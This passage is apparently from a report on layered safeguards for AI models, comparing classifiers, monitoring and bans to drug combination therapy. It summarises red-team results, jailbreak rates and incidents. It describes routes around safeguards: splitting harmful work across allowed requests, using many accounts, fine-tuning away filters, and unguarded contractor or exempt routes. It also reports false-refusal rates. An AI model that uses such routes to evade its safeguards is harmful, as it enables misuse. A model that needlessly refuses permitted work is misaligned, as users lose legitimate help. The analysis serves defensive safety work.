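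### How much the red-teaming shows

Having people try to break the whole system is a stricter test than running a fixed set of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, offering a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. The testers found between 1 and 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in each version.

With so few vulnerabilities, chance has a large effect on the rates. If testers would find m vulnerabilities on average in a test of a given size, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of finding exactly k as

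e^(−m)mᵏ / k!.

A 95% interval contains the values of m that make the actual result reasonably likely. For a test that found one vulnerability, it runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the rates in the table.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
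| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals include every rate from 10.0 to 20.5 per million, so the table doesn't establish that any system is better than another. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time.

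The three newer systems together provide somewhat stronger evidence of progress. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all four had the same underlying rate, the oldest would have at least 13 of the 21 only about 4.5% of the time. The newer designs are probably better as a group, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reading both sides of the conversation and how much from adding the probe.

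The calculation also treats each query as a separate chance of success, although testers learn as they go. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team replaced four of the eight questions for the last two systems. For those two, the team gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria, which should have made the testers' work easier and the newer systems look slightly worse.

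Other measures of effort were mixed. In the oldest system, four jailbreaks obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the testers' estimates. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. But these complete jailbreaks were almost as common per query as in the oldest system, at 4.4 per million queries compared with 5.8. The high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find. The only high-risk vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

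The choice of testers may matter more than any of these differences. The universal jailbreaks for the cascade came from experts outside the paid program. The intervals in the table account for chance variation among testers of the same kind, but not for better testers, so the rates don't measure the risk from a skilled attacker.

### Protecting a model that anyone can download

Classifiers around a model are little use once people can download the model and run it without them, so its developer has to build the protection into the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this and found that they had different weaknesses.

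One safeguard was to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the most strictly filtered one, it discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The model showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

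The other was circuit breaking, in which developers train the model further after its main training so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to its original ones, while activations for harmless text stay much the same. The knowledge may still be in the model, but the model can no longer use it properly.

The team used questions that are not themselves dangerous to measure what the models knew about biology related to weapons. Someone could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed questions that a model could guess from the answers alone. The team also used a version of the test in which the model couldn't compare the options.

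Attackers can try to restore missing knowledge by training the model on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Existing circuit-breaking safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

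Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the attacker gave the model the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, because filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even with the abstract.

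| Attacker's approach | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on biology text | Resists | Fails much sooner | Resists |
| Supplies the relevant information | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Does both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Each safeguard covers the other's weakness, but together they still fail against an attacker who trains the model and then supplies the information. Combining drugs protects a patient because a cell rarely has both of the mutations it needs to resist them. An attacker can make both changes deliberately, one after the other, and already knows that each works, so combining the safeguards adds a step to the attack but doesn't make success rare.

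The practical harm depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who has a document with the dangerous information can also read it without a model. They suggest that companies that keep their models private could even use this weakness, by training a model on filtered data and giving only trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material.

The team also tried a third safeguard, training the models on false information about biological threats. This seemed likely to strengthen the filtering, but it gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Two safeguards that sound complementary may not be, so developers have to test them together.

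These results all come from small models and questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They show that the two safeguards fail in different ways, but not how much either would hinder someone trying to build a weapon with a much more capable model.

### Tests of current stacks

Companies' own tests of current models combine all these layers, so they show how well the layers work together but seldom which layer stopped an attack. The results also depend on what the company counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a real jailbreak.

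Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A "critical" jailbreak would rate as severe on all four. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model. Less serious jailbreaks could still exist.

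Three outside organizations tested Fable 5.1's computer-security safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 24 pieces of vulnerable code and got no working exploits. It also asked 200 questions, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. It got useful answers to two, both from the second half.

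These are good results, but the tests were small. At the rate measured for the oldest system in the earlier table, 6,500 queries would find an average of only 0.12 high-risk vulnerabilities, so even that system would usually have passed. The comparison is loose, because those tests concerned weapons of mass destruction and the specialists may be more skilled than the testers in Anthropic's paid program. Even if one in 33 harmful questions could get a useful answer, Gray Swan would have had about a 5% chance of getting no useful answers to 100 questions. Britain's AI Security Institute did break Constitutional Classifiers, but it needed roughly 100 times as many queries as Trajectory Labs sent.

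Anthropic also ran its own automated test, in which an AI attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model per run. The attacker learned when the safeguards blocked it and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

Larger automated tests can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an average. AI4I's red-team study made hundreds of thousands of attack attempts on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with three AI judges voting on each apparent success. It concluded that more weaknesses remain than the overall figures suggest.

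One of Anthropic's tests separates the layers by sending harmful requests in seven languages to models without their classifiers, probes or monitoring. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of the requests, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5. On Anthropic's chat service, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, at 99.5% compared with 98.5%. Testing the models only without the system prompt would therefore have ranked them wrongly for that service.

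The system prompt made up for much of the refusal training's weakness on these requests, but nobody was revising the requests to get around the prompt. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a system prompt made no difference to the larger of the two automated searches.

The results for Fable 5.1 may not apply to Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5.2, which was released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

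Based on Gray Swan's November figures for chemical weapons, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon, two other current models. These estimates are rough because they assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Still, the difference between the two models matters less to someone who can keep trying.

FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its model rankings. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defenses that some developers already use. Companies with weak safeguards would benefit most from adopting it. But if every company used similar layers, a jailbreak that worked against one company's safeguards might be more likely to work against the others', so developers would still have reason to keep some of their safeguards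 different from those of other companies.

Trajectory Labs also found a weakness that no choice of blocking layers would fix. It reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic judged one to be permitted use and the other ten to consist of requests that its policy allows individually. Four of those ten led to a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. When testers stated their overall aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

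Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If that is wrong, another classifier that judges one conversation at a time would not solve the problem, even if its errors differed from those of the existing layers. The harm appears only when someone connects the separate requests, some of which may go to another company's model.

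## What does monitoring add to safeguards that block?

Blocking layers check one conversation at a time, so they cannot connect separate requests like those Trajectory Labs used. Monitoring can connect them because the developer keeps a record of each account's activity. It also lets the developer act against the person as well as the request, usually by closing the account, which limits how many times that person can try.

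### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with automated systems that score some or all conversations for signs of misuse and link the results by account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an account that passes a risk threshold for biology or cybersecurity gets a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human review as well. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together, for example, count against a user. After the review, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole product.

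People review flagged accounts because serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate system mostly flags innocent users. Suppose 100 accounts in a million belong to people planning serious harm, and the system flags 90% of these and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,090 accounts, and only 90 of them would belong to people planning serious harm.

Developers must store conversations to link them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it is not enough. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. Many business customers found this hard to accept, so the company designed a system that lets them store the data themselves. Automated monitoring still scans the data, but flags go to the customer's own staff.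 *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

Identity checks support monitoring by making it harder for banned users to open new accounts and by letting developers give verified professionals help that other users cannot get. OpenAI runs trusted access programs of this kind for security researchers and life-science organizations, and continues to monitor the people in them.

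### Limiting the number of attempts

Suppose each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a jailbreak. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. To get the same result without bans, the developer would need another blocking layer that stopped 98% of the attempts that got past the existing layers.

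Monitoring can lead to a ban, which reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make, much as a smaller infection gives bacteria fewer chances to mutate. Adding another classifier instead lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. The monitoring system can identify an attacker from enough of the failed attempts that come before a successful jailbreak, even if it wouldn't recognize the successful one. The blocking layers have already caught many of those failures.

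In practice, a ban does not arrive after a fixed number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of finding a jailbreak before being banned is

q / (q + (1 − q)b).

If an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding (q) and a failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned (b), the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is again about 2%. If b is also 1 in 1,000, that chance is 50%. Monitoring therefore helps only if a failed attempt is much more likely to get the attacker banned than an attempt is to succeed.

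The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that a ban ends the search, but either assumption can be wrong. Someone with 35 accounts that each allow 20 attempts has 700 attempts and a 50% chance of success. Practice on other models may also give an attacker better prompts from the start. If it raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 20, the 20 attempts on a single account give a 64% chance of success. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak from somebody else needs only one attempt.

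The 660,000-query search that Britain's AI Security Institute ran against Constitutional Classifiers would have needed 33,000 accounts at 20 queries each. Most individuals probably couldn't obtain that many, but large, well-funded organizations can obtain thousands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a campaign with more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The campaign's aim was to copy Claude's abilities into other models, not to find jailbreaks.

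### Bans as a cost in time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat a ban as a delay. They consider a hypothetical developer and a novice attacker with less than $30,000. If the attacker needs answers to r requests and would make Q requests a day without safeguards, the project takes r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, the time spent getting those requests answered despite refusals and bans, for a total of

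r/Q + E(r).

For example, an attacker who needs 90 requests and makes three a day will take 30 days. If jailbreaking and replacing banned accounts add half a day per request, the project takes 75 days, and an attacker who would give up after two months never finishes.

To measure the added time, the developer runs two tests. In the main one, testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered. Instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. Separating the tests lets the main team spend its time on jailbreaks instead of on recovering accounts.

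The developer then estimates how many attackers would persist for that long and how likely they would be to succeed. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also assumes that the AI model affects the risk only by changing how long a project takes. Developers can still use it to compare a ban with a better classifier, since both make a project take longer.

### Finding a jailbreak and retraining against it

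Developers can also learn from monitoring which attacks work. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, New York University and the research program MATS proposed relying more on watching for new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. Their paper, *Rapid Response*, contrasts this with trying to build a defense that withstands every jailbreak. The researchers gave each of five defenses a few successful examples of an attack, along with many similar ones that a language model generated from them, then measured how often new attempts of the same kind succeeded.

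Retraining works best if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that universal jailbreaks changed fairly slowly, so a detector trained on recent examples could stay useful for a while. For radically new jailbreaks, the researchers instead looked for the aim that all jailbreaks share, which is to make a model break its safety policies.

Developers now use this approach routinely, alongside strong classifiers. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, changes its safeguards and tests the jailbreaks again. It also runs automated attacks to find new jailbreaks while a model is in use. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks. The safeguards at first reduced this to 10.0%, then to zero after further changes.

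That zero applies to one attack. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between them. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, though it had much more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

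Retraining also has to happen before someone can finish a harmful project. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues updates its models and classifiers daily and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In the paper's simulated worst case, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the paper's example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers need time to complete their projects. If the developer couldn't repair the safeguards within the month, it could still restrict access to the model. But a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

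### What developers have caught

Anthropic's report from September 2026 covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists five of the cases.

| Case | What had happened | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research to alter the chikungunya virus | A classifier blocked every related exchange | Banned the accounts; the operator was back within days |
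| Planning of bird flu experiments | The user exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks | Banned the user |
| Grant application for research on poxviruses | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour | Banned the user |
| Data theft using a customer's stolen access key | The attackers used the key for about three weeks | Banned the accounts and contacted victims and authorities |
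| Dating apps that passed off AI characters as people | The characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Banned the accounts and informed other AI companies |

The dating apps show most clearly what monitoring adds. Their instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed how the operators were deceiving and charging users. Investigators could see this only by looking at the whole operation. In another case, they traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account, which a French advertising agency was using to publish political articles. Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built a real audience.

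The chikungunya case shows how investigating one blocked request can uncover a wider operation. Anthropic's classifier had stopped the request, but the company investigated because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI developers and governments. After the operator returned, Claude gave editorial help with reports on the same research. The platform also began sending biology requests to models with more permissive safeguards.

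Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, since the same research could help develop vaccines. In the bird flu case, it judged Claude's help to be mostly clerical. Its classifiers had kept this work off its stronger models, which limited what the user gained in the weeks before anyone noticed.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a banned influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned and seemed to be using other companies' models as well. A ban by one company may only slow down attackers who use several companies' models, which is why developers share what they find.

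In a Canadian case, the difficulty was deciding what to do after banning an account. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity, and the company banned it after human review. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police allege that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge the following February.

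O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that reviewers had not alerted the police to an account because they had seen no credible and imminent plan. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because users may not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would report the account. After police released the suspect's name, the company discovered a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

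These reports cannot show how much misuse developers catch overall through monitoring. Developers can only describe the cases they found, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones.

### Help that a ban cannot take back

A ban stops future help, but the user keeps any answers they already have. This matters less for long projects, where a ban halfway through can still prevent much of the harm. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems at many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them considerably. It also expects serious cyberattacks to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges.

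Some harm happens within hours. In one data theft that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The poxvirus application was finished in one hour. Monitoring that takes days can help identify those responsible and prevent their next attack, but only a blocking layer could have prevented the first one.

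### Whether monitoring misses what classifiers miss

If a developer builds its monitoring on the same language model as its classifiers, a disguise that gets past one may get past the other, as happened with the language-model judges that Yang tested. Monitoring is more likely to catch someone who makes repeated harmful requests, but only if its misses vary from one request to the next. On a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's real-time system for GPT-5.6 recognized 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples. If a monitoring system had the same miss rate, and its misses were independent, it would miss five harmful requests in a row 0.03% of the time. If a disguise that worked once worked every time, the system would miss all five 19.4% of the time.

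OpenAI tries to reduce such overlap. Its stated aim is "to decorrelate our safeguards", so it keeps the training that teaches its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separate from its classifiers and from the safeguards that act after a response. But safeguards trained separately can still make the same errors. Karne's monitors, for example, were more likely to miss the requests that the model itself failed to refuse.

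Monitoring may also depend on the classifiers for its leads, as the second stage of a cascade depends on the first. The chikungunya investigation began with a blocked request, so Anthropic might never have looked if the classifier had missed it.

Other leads don't depend on how a language model reads a request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public information among its sources. A tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In two further biology cases, its classifier allowed most of the work on toxins because the compounds were new and had possible medical uses. Anthropic still banned the users, because they were connecting from countries it doesn't serve.

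These cases make it plausible that monitoring catches some of what classifiers miss, but they don't show how often both fail. To find out, a developer could have testers carry out long, simulated misuse projects from ordinary accounts without warning its investigators. It could then count how many projects the classifiers missed, how many the investigators missed, and how many both missed.

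## What corresponds to taking every dose?

A patient adheres to a drug combination by taking every dose of every drug. For an AI model, adherence means every safeguard always works as it did in testing, on every route to the model. A route is any way of sending the model a request, such as a chatbot, a cloud company's service or a contractor's account.

A small unguarded route can matter more than the quality of the safeguards on the others. Suppose that a classifier misses a share m of the attacks it checks, and that a share u of all attacks arrives by a route where the classifier is off. The share that gets past is

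(1 − u)m + u.

If m and u are both 1%, about 2% of attacks get through. A classifier that misses a tenth as many attacks lowers this only to 1.1%. The share u can also change quickly, because an attacker who learns of an unguarded route can use it every time, whereas patients miss doses more or less by chance.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the gap, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly, and Anthropic thinks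 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job testing its models.

The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. This one setting disabled two layers, even though they worked in different ways. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so it was probably the main layer left.

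A patient who misses every drug on the same day usually has a lower risk of resistance than one who misses a single drug. With AI safeguards, losing every layer at once is worse than losing some, because the model can then give a harmful answer without being jailbroken. Losing some layers is still dangerous, because an attacker can practice against those that remain.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate testing. Employees read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Sonnet 5 could have missed a disguised request, but people had less reason to disguise their requests when there was no classifier to get past.

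A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biology requests. The company closed this route the day an outsider reported it, after it had been open for several weeks.

Anthropic says the classifier gap makes it more likely that other similar problems exist. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes another example from the company's report, in which a filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had failed unnoticed for several generations of models. Mowshowitz suspects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers have often gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

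### Exempt users and older models

Developers deliberately leave classifiers off some routes, exempting some of the biologists and security researchers they trust. In May 2025 Anthropic listed abuse of these exemptions as one way an attacker might get lasting help with a weapon.

According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic tries to prevent abuse of exemptions by vetting the users who receive them, monitoring what they do, looking for leaked access keys and setting security requirements. It considers such abuse unlikely but not implausible, and expects to grant more exemptions over time. Stolen keys are a realistic danger, as the three-week data theft with a customer's key showed.

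An exemption can also take the form of a separate model. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 (the numbers a model learns in training). But its blocking classifiers cover less, so Anthropic offers it by invitation only, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Restricting who can use Mythos 5 replaces some of the classifiers.

Older models can have weaker safeguards too. Anthropic protects some of its models less heavily because it believes they could add little to an attacker's abilities, even without safeguards. In September 2026 it said its safeguards on 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. A news story carried by WDBO reports that the company blocks a much wider range of biology on its newer models because it can no longer rule out that they could help a sophisticated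 user.

Giving a weaker model weaker safeguards is like giving a smaller dose for a milder infection, and is sensible if the developer has judged the model's abilities correctly. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, was available for only the last part of the period the report covers, so its absence from these cases doesn't show that attackers avoid those safeguards.

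### Other platforms and other languages

Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic regularly sends the same test prompts to both services and its own platform to check that the classifiers block the same content on all three. This resembles a health worker watching a tuberculosis patient swallow each drug, but the testing reveals a missing safeguard only on the platforms tested.

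Anthropic described these checks in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors. It later acknowledged that its February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It also changed its assessment of the risk from biological and chemical weapons that month from "very low" to "low".

Test prompts also cover only certain kinds of content. A classifier that works well on English text may do worse on other languages, images or audio, and a developer cannot know its miss rate on them without testing it. Anthropic's seven-language test of Fable 5.1, for example, left out the classifiers, so it measured only the model's own behavior.

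Safeguards can do much worse on unfamiliar material even when nobody is trying to evade them. The rules Yang tested missed only 6% of harmful actions in a collection the developers had used to improve the rules, but 53% in the cloud-computing collection. A change of language or medium could have a similar effect, though Yang did not test this.

### Outages

When a classifier breaks down, a system can either stop answering (failing closed) or carry on without it (failing open). Failing closed is like a tablet that contains every drug in the regimen, because the user gets either an answer protected by the classifier or no answer.

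Under Anthropic's policy, if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests, the company would treat the outage as somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, but worse. It expects such outages to be rare.

The company argues that its safeguards are sufficient even if they can be bypassed on some days. It had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of no such jailbreaks since May 2025, although it had taken longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks found privately.

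Anthropic can tolerate occasional gaps in its defenses because it expects someone trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If the defenses fail one day in ten, a person who needs help on 30 separate days would take about 300 days to get it. But someone who can ask everything in a single session needs the defenses to fail on only one day. Anthropic says it isn't confident about how much someone could gain from such a session.

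### Weights outside the developer's control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot enforce adherence, because users can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, gives longer-lasting protection, but users can defeat that too.

How much this matters depends on how capable the available models are. According to the ai.rud.is post, freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are as capable as Mythos 5. If so, restricting Mythos 5 does little to stop an attacker who can use one of those instead. Someone could also steal a private model's weights and run it without safeguards, though Anthropic believes most attackers would find this very difficult.

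### A judge that changed without notice

A safeguard can be switched on everywhere and still differ from the one the developer tested. Yang came across an example in October 2026 while testing language-model judges. For one judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 in all 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them.

Twelve of the 50 changes followed a refusal in the transcript, and two left some other trace. The other 36 showed up only in a log of which model answered each call. Without that log, an evaluation would have reported two models' results as one model's.

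The changes were also uneven. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud-focused collection, 50% in the second and 32% in the third. Comparing the judge's performance across the three collections would therefore have partly meant comparing two different models.

Another of Yang's results shows how much the model version can matter. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 harmful actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, and Sonnet 5 on four. The two tests also delivered the actions to the models differently, though Yang attributes most of the difference in misses to the version. A developer who tested one version and unknowingly ran the other would have a safeguard with very different rates of misses and false alarms.

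This can easily happen when a developer requests a model by a general name. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" 1,638 times and got deepseek-v4-flash every time. From the name alone, Yang could not have told which version answered, or whether it had changed since the last test.

Yang draws no conclusion about why Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some higher-risk requests go to a less capable model or get no answer. The judge's batches were full of dangerous actions, so Anthropic's safeguards may have mistaken its work for misuse. If so, one safeguard changed another, as one drug can alter another's effect.

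In a later test, a safeguard clearly interfered with a judge. Yang gave a Claude Haiku judge risky computer commands written by another team, and a filter on the platform stopped every response in four batches, so the judge returned no verdict on 40 commands. A gate that allows commands when it receives no verdict would have let all 40 run.

### Side effects

Patients often skip doses or stop treatment because of side effects. The main side effects of AI safeguards are false refusals and computing cost, and both give developers a reason to weaken a layer, exempt users from it or leave it off.

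Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later versions, the first of which used the same basic design.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
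| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cheapest system refused slightly more requests than the two before it. Its figure comes from the December 2025 trial, in which it recorded what it would have blocked but didn't block anything.

Refusals fall mostly on people who work in sensitive fields, so an average refusal rate of 0.05% can still mean a heavy burden for a few people. If refusals were spread evenly, a person who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one. Instead, a biologist may face many refusals while most users never see one.

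Fable 5, released in June 2026, had more noticeable side effects. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to a less capable model. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects.

Accuracy fell especially sharply on science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks the model handled itself and 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% suggests that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

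In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards and reported about 85% fewer switches for biology requests in its tests. A better classifier can reduce false refusals without missing more attacks, just as a better drug can have fewer side effects. A developer can also reduce false refusals by raising the threshold for blocking, but then the classifier misses more attacks. Testers can't tell from the number of switches which of these happened, so they have to measure the miss rate again after each change.

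Side effects can also lead to exemptions. According to IT Brief, Fable 5's safeguards block many actions that are part of routine security testing, and will until Anthropic has better ways to limit those actions to trusted users. Exempting those users would help the people most affected, but it would also create more accounts worth stealing.

Even a rare side effect can cause trouble if users don't know about it. At first, users got no notice when Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced language models. WinBuzzer puts the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%, but those users included AI researchers, who objected strongly. Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible and issued an apology, which Willison quotes.

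### How many layers users can tolerate

Drug toxicity limits how many drugs a patient can take, and false refusals similarly limit how many safeguards a service can use. If a service can refuse at most a share T of harmless requests, and each layer refuses a share f with no overlap between layers, the service can use about T/f layers. With a limit of 0.1% and layers that each refuse 0.03%, it can use three layers.

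The layers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* would far exceed any such limit. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts to each of their seven safeguards and to the whole stack. The unprotected model refused 8% of them. The system prompt alone raised this to 39%, and the guard model and the middle probe each raised it to 26%. At least one of the safeguards, tested separately, led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts, while the whole stack refused 83%.

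The 23 extra refusals were for prompts that no safeguard refused on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to interactions between the layers. Two drugs that are safe separately can similarly become toxic when taken together.

On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests predicted that the stack would refuse 90%, and it refused all but two. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the prompts resembled harmful ones. They still show that a developer cannot work out a stack's side effects from separate tests of its layers. The refusals also came with little protection, since most of the layers had no measurable effect on the larger attack.

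Doctors prefer to combine drugs with different side effects, so that no organ bears all the damage. Unlike side effects, false refusals by AI safeguards do less harm when they overlap, because a harmless request that two layers would refuse is still refused only once. A layer that works differently from the others may catch attacks they miss, but it may also refuse harmless requests that they would allow.

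### Who checks that safeguards stay on

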